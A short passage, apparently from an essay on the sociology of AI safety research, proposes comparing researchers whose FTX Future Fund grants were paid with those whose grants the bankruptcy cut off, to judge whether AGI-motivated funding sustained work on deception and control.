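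Even a complete collection of papers, forum posts and reports would not show what people would have studied if nobody had imagined AGI. That requires a comparison group, which the collapse of the FTX Future Fund might provide. One could compare safety researchers who had already received their grants with those whose grants the bankruptcy stopped. If the second group moved to jailbreaks or ordinary machine learning while the first stayed with deception and control, money from people worried about AGI was probably sustaining work on deception and control.
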